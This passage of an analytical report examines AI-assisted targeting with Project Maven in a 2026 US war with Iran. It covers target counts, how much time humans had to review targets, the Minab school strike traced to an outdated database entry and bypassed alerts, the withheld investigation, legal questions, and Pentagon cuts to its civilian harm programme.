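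Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises, to learn how the army had built such software. The study does not define "performance", but the word most likely means speed and output. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits the technology with cutting the life cycle of a target "from days to minutes".

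The published comparison does not include an error rate, so readers can't tell whether the 20 people chose the right targets as often as the 2,000 did. Error rates probably exist, because the exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and whoever sets up an exercise knows what each target really is, so the army could have counted the mistakes. It also had a contractor continuously testing the software.

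The comparison also does not show what the 2,000 people were doing. If most of them were copying coordinates from one system to another, the army lost little checking by doing without them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at its start, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software "we were spending like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" the data and 97% collecting it. For 2,000 people, 3% is equivalent to 60 people working full-time on analysis, three times what 20 people could supply even if they did nothing else. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the 2003 cell, but even on his numbers, replacing 2,000 people with 20 for the same output means less human analysis of each target.

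Some of Probasco's findings are encouraging. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and had the developers improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could deal with the source of the errors, unlike the analyst in the warehouse example, who could only reject one flag at a time. However, they had engineers beside them and a new version of the software every 90 days, which most of Maven's 50,000 users presumably don't have. The corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, also had reservations and gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

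Army leaders hoped to use Maven to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. A single 20-person cell working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, compared with 9.6 minutes in the earlier illustration. The goal may assume several units working at once, but unless many more people share the work, staff would have no time to phone an analyst or wait for a drone to make another pass.

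### Target counts in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and US officials said that AI was helping them process intelligence and find targets. Several counts of targets have circulated since, but all of them refer to targets struck, and none shows how many targets Maven suggested or how many of its suggestions people rejected.

The figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours spread from a Washington Post report, which The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The report's opening paragraphs cite three people on Maven's role but give no source for the number. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, credited the Post for the figure, and CSIS wrote "more than 1,000" without naming a source, so the agreement among these reports only weakly confirms it.

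Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites reports of nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, and the Post reported that Central Command's total had reached 5,500 by 11 March. On 8 April, the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Stanley gave Congress a similar total in May.

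| Targets struck, running total | Reached by | Origin | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Day 1 | Press report, no source given for the number | 1,000 |
| Nearly 2,000 | Day 4 | Press reports cited by Völkerrechtsblog | About 330 |
| 5,500 | Day 12 | The Washington Post | About 440 |
| More than 13,000 | Day 38 | White House | About 290 |

These numbers roughly match an independent estimate. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to CSIS, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House total fits the bottom of that range.

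People have sometimes repeated the total inaccurately. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment spoke of over 13,000 strikes "conducted with AI assistance". The White House had counted targets, not strikes, and one target can be struck several times. For the same war, an Israeli official reported 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Feldstein's claim that AI assisted the strikes has more support, since Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on all 13,000 targets. But Stanley was the official in charge of both systems and was asking Congress to back their expansion. "Enabling" could also mean anything from discovering a target to displaying it on a map.

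Many of the targets were already known. The United States had prepared target lists for a war with Iran for decades, a former senior defence official told the Post, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. The scale of the opening day is therefore weaker evidence of Maven's effect than it seems. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but experts cited by RTÉ put it at only about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The number of targets an air force can hit in a day also depends on how many missiles and aircraft it has ready.

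Staff had chosen most of these 1,000 targets in advance, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 doesn't show that each got 86 seconds of review. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials explain that reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. To give 1,000 targets two hours each over two days, Central Command would have needed 125 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At the campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day, it would have needed 86. The US military is large enough to supply that many reviewers, so the pace alone doesn't prove that review was impossible.

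The vetting process showed signs of strain. Three people familiar with it told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Another said that the volume could have overwhelmed the intelligence analysts attached to Central Command. The military was also sending in extra analysts to vet targets, which suggests that it knew it had too few. The sites struck on the first day included a school in Minab that was on the US target list.

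### What officials mean by a final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a briefing on 11 March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. Donald Trump told Time magazine that he wouldn't allow AI to make them, according to Good Morning America (2026).

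Cooper was describing how fast software can sort data, not how long an officer looks at a target. Stanley's account is more ambiguous. He told Congress that the software had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds", but also that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, and neither figure measures how long review takes.

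Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told a Council on Foreign Relations meeting that software may discover a target, but a human, usually a three-star commander, decides whether to hit it. He said the process can take "single-digit minutes" for targets that appear during the fighting, and that rubber-stamping becomes a concern if commanders come under heavy pressure to find more targets. At the same meeting, Feldstein asked how much time meaningful review needs, and whether seventy seconds or a couple of minutes might be enough. At the campaign's average pace, a single commander who did nothing but approve targets for eight hours a day would have had 84 seconds for each. In practice, several commanders probably shared the work and approved many targets as lists.

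On 16 September 2026, Feldstein and four other witnesses discussed the subject before members of Congress. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. According to the witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the other four came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Joe Chapa, the witness from the university, had been the Air Force department's chief responsible AI ethics officer.

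The hearing carried less weight than "testimony to Congress" implies, because the commission examines human rights and can't write defence legislation, and no serving Pentagon official was on the witness list. Some of the organisations there had also taken firm positions beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. But the witnesses' main point doesn't depend on supporting a ban. Remarks published by CSET support it with a different argument, that a human in the loop provides accountability only "in the thin sense" that we know whom to blame. According to the remarks, real control takes training, certification, regular exercises and engineers working with the units.

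An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) had offered a reply in July, arguing that judgement doesn't have to come at the last moment. A commander can decide beforehand where a system may operate, what counts as a target, how confident the software must be and when to abort. An operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond may add nothing by clicking "approve". This is a fair objection to last-second approval, and it is close to Santoro's argument for setting the balance of errors in advance. But limits set in advance can't correct a false record. If the database lists a clinic as an arms depot, the clinic will satisfy the commander's criteria, and only someone who checks the site itself will find the mistake.

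A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress that month would require such a check. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence. This comes closer to effective review than another signature would, because it requires separate information. Much would depend on the bill's definitions. An old target database is a non-AI source, so a commander could comply by consulting the same record that caused the software's error. A target that analysts listed ten years ago, and that Maven only moved up the ranking, might not count as AI-generated.

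The government's position seems to have changed little since, as Bessent's remarks on the understanding with China in November went no further.

### Where the saved time goes

Maven's supporters argue that it gives people more time to think. CSIS writes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because analysts still validate its labels and can concentrate on what matters. CSIS bases this claim on what Maven lets analysts do and gives no measurement of how well they do it.

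Cukor's estimate shows that time saved by software could go into analysing each target for longer or into handling more targets. If a staff spends 97 minutes collecting data on a target and 3 minutes analysing it, software that cuts the collecting to 7 minutes leaves 93 minutes for analysis, provided the number of targets stays the same. If the staff handles twice as many targets in the same time, it has 43 minutes to analyse each one. If it handles ten times as many, it has 3 minutes for each, as before, because all the time saved has gone into handling more targets.

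Officials' published statements suggest that they wanted much of the gain as speed and volume. Stanley's statement measures success by targets struck, time saved and users added, and contains no figures for errors, rejected nominations or civilian deaths. The 18th Airborne Corps also aimed to make more decisions an hour. Commanders had a serious reason for wanting a faster pace. People familiar with the campaign told the Post that it reduced Iran's ability to strike back, so slower review can also lead to deaths.

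Defense One concluded from the school strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps. One error can't establish that, because slow staffs working from paper maps have also hit the wrong building. The extra analysts sent to Central Command show that some effort went into checking. Outsiders can tell that output was high, but they would need review times and rejection rates from before and after Maven arrived to tell how much more or less checking each target received.

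AI could do more of the checking. Albergotti argues that software would probably have caught what the analysts missed at Minab, because it can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than they can. But he reports that the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones already on the list. Reviewers commonly sent an old target for computer comparison only after noticing something odd about it, so a reviewer with too little time to notice anything odd would not have asked for one.

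## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building was on the US target list as a military site, and the US military's preliminary inquiry concluded that its own forces had struck it by mistake. Nobody has shown that AI chose the school. The case matters here because outsiders can use leaks and satellite images to trace one wrong target through most of the steps that should have removed it from the list, which they can't do for most of the other 13,000 or so targets in the campaign.

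### The morning of 28 February

In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) reconstructed the day for the Associated Press. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers called parents to pick up their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but witnesses put it roughly half an hour later. One father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit.

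The weapon was very probably a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only US forces used in this war. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack struck the school individually, along with 12 other structures in the adjoining compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Somebody had therefore selected the school building as a separate target, and the children were not killed by a stray missile meant for the base.

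Counts of the dead differ, and most of them began with Iranian officials.

| Dead | Who gave the count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 149 students | An official of Iran's education ministry | 1 March |
| 168 | Iranian state media | Early March |
| At least 175, most of them children | Iranian officials and state media, in American press reports | 11 March |
| 156, including 120 students and a foetus | The prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April |
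| 157 to 168, with 157 identified by name, 123 of them children | Airwars | Updated 8 October |

Airwars (2026) has the best-documented count, because its researchers searched dozens of sources for each victim's name, age and relatives. The prosecutor's figure is close to that count and came after DNA tests on the remains. His figure is lower than the 168 that Iran was using in its propaganda, and an Iranian official had little reason to understate the number. CNN attributed a count of 168 children and 14 adults to state media. The total, 182, is higher than any other count and probably includes the adults twice.

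### An entry that nobody corrected

The school building had once been part of the Guard's naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base had gone up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. According to Air Force Times, Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

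The American record of the site was out of date. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. The Times reported that the DIA's coding still labelled the building a military target when the entry reached Central Command, whose officers then worked out the coordinates for the strike.

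Bloomberg described the database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), in a June 2026 investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarised. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its data by hand. The DIA plans to replace it with an automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. In 2020, more than five years before the strike, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew public attention to long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. It also urged the DIA to make a fuller plan for involving future MARS users.

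In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official went further, telling Frankel that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Bloomberg found at least two intelligence databases that the military has never connected to the authoritative one.

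The missing link can't be the whole explanation, because staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school and nobody updated the entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and sports field were already there. Newer pictures might have drawn attention to the change, but the old ones should have shown it too. Albergotti offers a likely reason why reviewers missed it. Unless they compared the pictures with even older ones, reviewers who all started out believing the site was a naval base had little reason to doubt it.

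The entry was also neglected because the DIA had other priorities. According to the Times, the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy a low priority. The newspaper recalled George Tenet telling Congress, after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, that database maintenance had suffered "as our work force has been spread thin".

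### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Old entries are normal in a database of this size. When the DIA's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officers at Central Command are also responsible for checking information from other agencies.

The software that staff use to develop targets showed repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored the alerts and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen wrote that commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of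 the war.

If this account is accurate, the software's alerts were sound and people overrode them, which is the reverse of automation bias. It doesn't look much like algorithm aversion either, since nobody has suggested that the commanders distrusted the alerts. They apparently knew that the data was old and accepted the risk. Frequent warnings also lose their effect, and when many entries in a database are stale, a busy officer can't tell from an alert on one entry that it is worse than the rest.

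The military hasn't published the number of alerts or how long a re-check takes. If comparing a target's entry with current imagery takes an hour, 25 analysts could have checked all 1,000 targets for the opening day in one 40-hour week. The New Arab reports that analysts couldn't update everything before the strikes began, so they may have been too few, started too late, or had many more than 1,000 entries to check. Commanders could still have held back the targets that nobody had checked. The base, which the Guard used for cruise missiles, was a somewhat urgent target, but the attack could have hit the other 12 structures and left the school until somebody had looked at it.

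It's unclear whether vetting took place. The Decoder calls this step optional, but doctrine requires it for planned targets, so "optional" presumably refers to fresh vetting of a target already on a list. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the command asked for vetting. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

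Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. Both remarks could be true, since a command can be at fault for not checking a target even if the military has failed to train enough people to do it.

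Less is known about the later steps:

- **No-strike list.** If the school had been on the list, a targeting officer should have found it there. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon, told Frankel that colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it had stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.
- **Damage estimate.** No account of it has become public. Even a careful estimate would have treated the school as the military target and counted only the civilians around it.
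- **Legal advice and approval.** The Washington Post couldn't establish who approved this target. A lawyer working from the DIA's label would have had no reason to object.

Nobody checked the building again just before impact either, because a Tomahawk missile has no crew overhead who might have seen parents gathering at the gate. The safety of the people inside therefore depended entirely on the earlier checks.

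The 2019 analyst had the information that would have saved the school but no authority over the target list. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 had at least known whom to call. The commanders who approved the 2026 targets did not have the analyst's information, although they had received an alert that they might lack it.

### Whether AI had a part

Within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had already examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists.

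The history of the entry supports the officials. The building was a military site when it entered the records, and the mistake was failing to notice that this had changed, which can happen without software. But the officials were speaking less than two weeks after the strike, and "unlikely" is weaker than a finding. The Post's sources also didn't know whether the school was among the locations that planners added in the final weeks. Maven may have moved an old entry up the list when nobody would otherwise have chosen it. Investigators could settle this from the system's records, if it kept them.

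Critics make two other arguments that don't depend on Maven having picked the school. Völkerrechtsblog objects to separating "human error" from the systems used in targeting, because those systems shape how people process intelligence and reach decisions. If so, the duty to verify a target should arguably extend to the system that presents it. An operator looking at Maven's combined map may assume that somebody has reconciled its sources, and at Minab the source that mattered wasn't connected. The people who integrated the system would then be at fault, and Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht thought investigators tend to overlook them.

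Critics' other argument is that AI let the military strike so many targets so quickly that people had no time to check them. CNN's report that commanders acted for expediency suggests that haste led them to skip a check, but there is much less evidence that AI caused the haste. Commanders had prepared the opening strikes in advance, and political leaders chose when the war would begin. In 1999, the staff that approved the Chinese embassy as a target was also rushing to find targets, without anything like Maven to speed up its work.

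AI could still have made the problem worse by letting staff prepare more targets than they could verify. To test this, investigators would need to know how many old entries Central Command approved for the first day, and how many it would have approved using Maven if it had kept the rule that someone must first clear each alert. If the second number were much lower, the decision to bypass the alerts would account for most of the risk. If staff could have cleared all the alerts in time, the pace of the work would do little to justify bypassing them.

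Software might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag such sites for a person to examine. This comparison would probably have flagged the school, but it would be less useful for identifying a newly opened clinic or a family sheltering in an empty warehouse. Commanders might also have bypassed the additional alert, as they reportedly did with existing ones.

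### The investigation and the unpublished report

After a strike, the US military assesses the damage in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the missile hit the intended target. For the Minab strike, according to Cohen, these two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that by early July nobody had asked the DIA to begin it.

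A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had opened a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and the official said it was meant to replace the third stage because agencies that might have contributed to the error shouldn't examine it. That concern is fair for the DIA, which supplied the old data. One of CNN's sources replied that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that the DIA's analysis could have served as evidence without the agency deciding who was at fault.

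The sources suspected another motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted Donald Trump's statement that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders who were still striking Iran therefore couldn't use what the interviews had revealed about the cause of the mistake, which was a serious problem because the same database supplied their next targets.

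The public account became less clear over the year. On 10 March, the White House promised that the Pentagon would release the full report and that Trump would accept its findings, according to Dawn's *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing* (2026). *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported the next day that the formal investigation had begun because a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The investigating general submitted the findings in April to Central Command, which has controlled the report since then. Central Command has an obvious interest in the result, because it commissioned the investigation and its officers produced the coordinates for the strike.

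Officials have given reasons for the delay. The US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the case was complex because the school was beside an active cruise missile base, according to Statement's *US Investigation Into Strike on Iranian School Nears Completion* (2026). US forces were attacking that part of Minab because of the base, but that doesn't explain why they aimed separately at a building with its own fence and a playground.

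*Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* (Pamuk and Singh, 2026) reported the president's remarks of 24 June. In July, he told Fox News that he didn't think a conclusive report was possible, but accepted that old intelligence might have led to the strike. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings that month and, according to Common Dreams, also asked for a plan of the Pentagon's corrective actions. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't received enough information.

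According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it, and no disciplinary action had come to light. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month. Middle East Eye reports that a UN fact-finding group has opened its own inquiry, but the group can't compel the Pentagon to hand over target folders.

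### Breach and crime

Most of the lawyers and organisations that have written about Minab think the United States may well have breached the duty of precaution, but they differ in how much they will conclude without the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) goes furthest, treating the use of outdated intelligence as showing that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. In Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Joseph Orenstein similarly argues that failing to keep intelligence current before approving a strike on a fixed installation itself violates Article 57, at least where the enemy can't prevent the attacker from observing the site.

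Other analyses are more cautious. Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake doesn't excuse it, and that US forces could be in breach if they failed to take necessary measures such as keeping no-strike lists up to date. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, whether a targeting error is a violation or a crime depends heavily on the circumstances, which are significant here because the site no longer looked like a base. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) sets out the law and lists questions for the investigation to answer. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining the available evidence for a breach in mid-November, when the official findings remained secret.

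An outdated entry does not in itself breach the law, which requires only what was feasible for the people who planned the attack. If analysts had examined recent images and honestly misread them, the United States would have a reasonable defence. But the site was a fixed building that the military could photograph from space, planners had years to prepare, and the target software reportedly prompted them to check. If CNN's account of the bypassed alerts is correct, it's hard to see what would have made the check infeasible. An entry that the system has marked as too old is also a weak basis for overcoming the presumption of protection in the Pentagon's manual.

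The introduction to Boothby's analysis also raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a base that it must have expected an enemy to attack. Defenders must keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible, but a defender's breach of that duty doesn't release the attacker from its own duty to take precautions. The question would matter more if the children had died from a blast aimed at the base, but the attack struck the school separately.

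A crime is much harder to establish. Human Rights Watch (2026) called in early March for prosecutions of anyone responsible for war crimes, and Al Jazeera concluded that the pattern of the strike might raise the question of whether the United States had targeted the school deliberately, since the building had been separate from the base for at least ten years. The pattern shows that the strike on the building was deliberate, but not that anyone involved knew it was a school, and the evidence so far suggests that they didn't. The US official who spoke to Frankel said that the people developing targets did not know, and an outdated database entry is enough to explain the aim point.

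The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts are a harder case. A commander learns little about a particular building from an alert that its entry is old, so he or she could truthfully say that a school never came to mind. But if commanders bypassed alerts on 300 targets, and each target had a 1% chance of having become civilian, they would have had a 95% chance of approving at least one civilian site. Courts disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and a prosecutor would first have to prove that the commanders understood the risk.

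No international court is likely to decide the matter soon. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, which could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral. The remaining option is American military justice, which can punish negligent dereliction of duty without proof of a war crime. But the people who might have neglected a duty range from whoever was responsible for the entry, who may have changed jobs several times since 2016, to the commanders who bypassed the alerts.

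### How far the leaks can be trusted

Satellite images show that the building was separate from the base and looked like a school, and several news organisations have independently confirmed this. Five of them have reported that outdated information led to the strike. Their sources were anonymous and may have overlapped, but the account fits the images. The report about the alerts has much weaker support, because it depends on three people who spoke to CNN. Central Command hasn't publicly responded to it, and nobody outside the military has seen the alerts or knows who dismissed them.

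The sources may also have been defending their own organisations. Central Command benefits from the account that the DIA supplied bad data, and the DIA benefits from the account that commanders ignored warnings about that data. Both accounts could be true, but the sources on each side had little reason to mention what their own organisation could have done. The investigating general could question both sides, which is one reason the unpublished report would be more useful than further leaks.

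Even a full report on Minab couldn't show how often such errors happen. If the same failure of review had led US forces to hit an empty warehouse that had stopped being an arms depot in 2016, probably nobody outside Iran would have noticed.

The military could estimate the error rate among the targets it struck by comparing a random sample of their database entries with imagery from the week before each strike. The sample would have to be fairly large. If analysts checked 300 targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 130 wrong targets among 13,000. A similar check of the targets still in the database would take longer, but analysts could correct the entries before anyone used them.

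## Audits, budgets and rules on what the institutions pay for and reward

Correcting old target records takes staff, and in 2022 the United States began hiring people whose duties included this work. Budgets, staffing figures and audits show whether an armed force has paid for the review it promises. They depend less on who is willing to talk than testimony does, although the officials who supply the figures have their own interests.

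### The civilian harm programme before the cuts

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm in January 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and the New York Times investigation of the air wars in Iraq and Syria. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan followed that August, with 11 objectives, 133 actions and a final deadline of September 2025. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it. Roughly 30 were at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon, and others joined the commands that plan and carry out strikes.

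Before a strike, the staff were to map where civilians lived and moved, keep the no-strike list current, and help commands use "red teams", people assigned to challenge the assumptions behind a target. A red team might have questioned the assumptions about the package in the white Corolla in Kabul. After a strike, the staff were to assess reports of harm, record them in a common database and use the results in training. They could supply the independent information that effective review needs, but they were advisers and lacked the authority to stop a strike, which effective review also needs.

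An early review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Civilian Harm* (2024), found that the plan captured 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies. The GAO also wanted the Pentagon to set performance goals and measure whether the plan was having any effect, but the Pentagon refused. As a result, the programme's defenders had no figures on its effect when its opponents came to power. Former officials told ProPublica that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths, but nobody had counted the bad strikes they prevented.

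The DoD Inspector General (2026) later assessed progress on the work as of February 2025. The report's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, while an appendix lists six and five. The grading was also lenient, because an action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or were on track, even if they were late. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions did. In principle, an objective could therefore be "mostly complete" with little more than a quarter of the work done or on track.

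The inspectors found many ordinary bureaucratic problems. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials met seven times in two years and didn't settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. Only a few commands had practised using their new civilian harm assessment teams. The database was supposedly on track for its first use in October 2025, but people who tested it found it unusable.

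The plan told the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to standardise the words that staff use for levels of certainty. That task is unfinished, and it directly affects what an operator can be held responsible for. The Joint Staff put standard terms into doctrine, but the inspectors objected that doctrine is only advice, and that the Joint Staff had not set how confident the intelligence must be before a commander may treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan hadn't asked for this. Without such a standard, an analyst may write "probable" to mean 60% and a commander may read it as 90%, and an investigator would struggle to say which of them made the mistake. In February 2026, the DoD Inspector General pursued the problem in a classified advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*.

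### What Hegseth's Pentagon cut, and why

In February 2025, a month after Pete Hegseth took office as defense secretary, the Army secretary and the acting head of policy each sent him proposals to close or shrink the Center. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the department-wide instruction behind it. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist.

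According to the inspectors, Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but staff had long been acting as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the programme's staff left or moved to other work. One command had shed most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025.

Former personnel told ProPublica in March 2026 that 90% of the programme was gone, a figure that has been widely repeated. If they are right, about 20 of the 200 people remained. The inspectors confirm heavy losses but give no percentage. ProPublica reported that the team at Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, fell from ten people to one before the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the campaign. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and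 Allam, 2026) puts the full staff there at 16, perhaps because it counts vacant posts.

One adviser working two 40-hour weeks could have spent about five minutes on each of the 1,000 targets of the war's first day. Sixteen advisers working the same hours could have spent about 77 minutes on each.

Current and former officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, gave the official explanation when he wrote to the inspectors in December 2025 that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Critics of the programme make a more substantial argument, summarised by ProPublica, that the law of war and the targeting process already protect civilians and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

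An earlier audit gives the critics some support. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command and its subordinates had followed doctrine and their own procedures before strikes, but had gaps in their records of civilian casualties. Because of those gaps, the command couldn't show that it was following policy or learn properly from its mistakes. An audit of procedures also can't establish whether anyone examined a target carefully. The reviewers of the Belgrade target would probably have passed one, because they held their meetings and matched their coordinates.

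The commanders whom the programme supposedly hampered didn't want to abolish it. In early 2025 Hegseth offered them a choice of a 65% staff cut, a small office in Washington or complete closure. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. The nine commanders' choice shows that they wanted to keep some of the programme, but not how much they would have spent on it, because full funding wasn't an option. Central Command argued in Hegseth's own terms, warning in a memo that cutting its team would make lethal operations less efficient, partly through "an increased risk of target misidentification".

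The legality of the cuts is disputed. One law requires the department to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties, and another requires it to have the Center. Colby told the inspectors that the Pentagon complies because it has named a senior official for the subject and the Center still has full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also requires that official to oversee compliance with the policy, and that the department lacks many of the people and tools for this. Both of their recommendations were unresolved when they published their report in May 2026. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

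Some outsiders distrust the inspectors. Just Security notes that the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and that the successor had earlier ties to the administration. The Center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" which played down the damage. If the inspectors were biased towards the Pentagon, their finding that it may be breaking the law is more credible.

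*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of the remaining civilian protection staff. By late August, Rose and Allam reported, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. The United States had co-founded an international group on protecting civilians, but the Pentagon sent nobody to the group's September meeting at NATO headquarters, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

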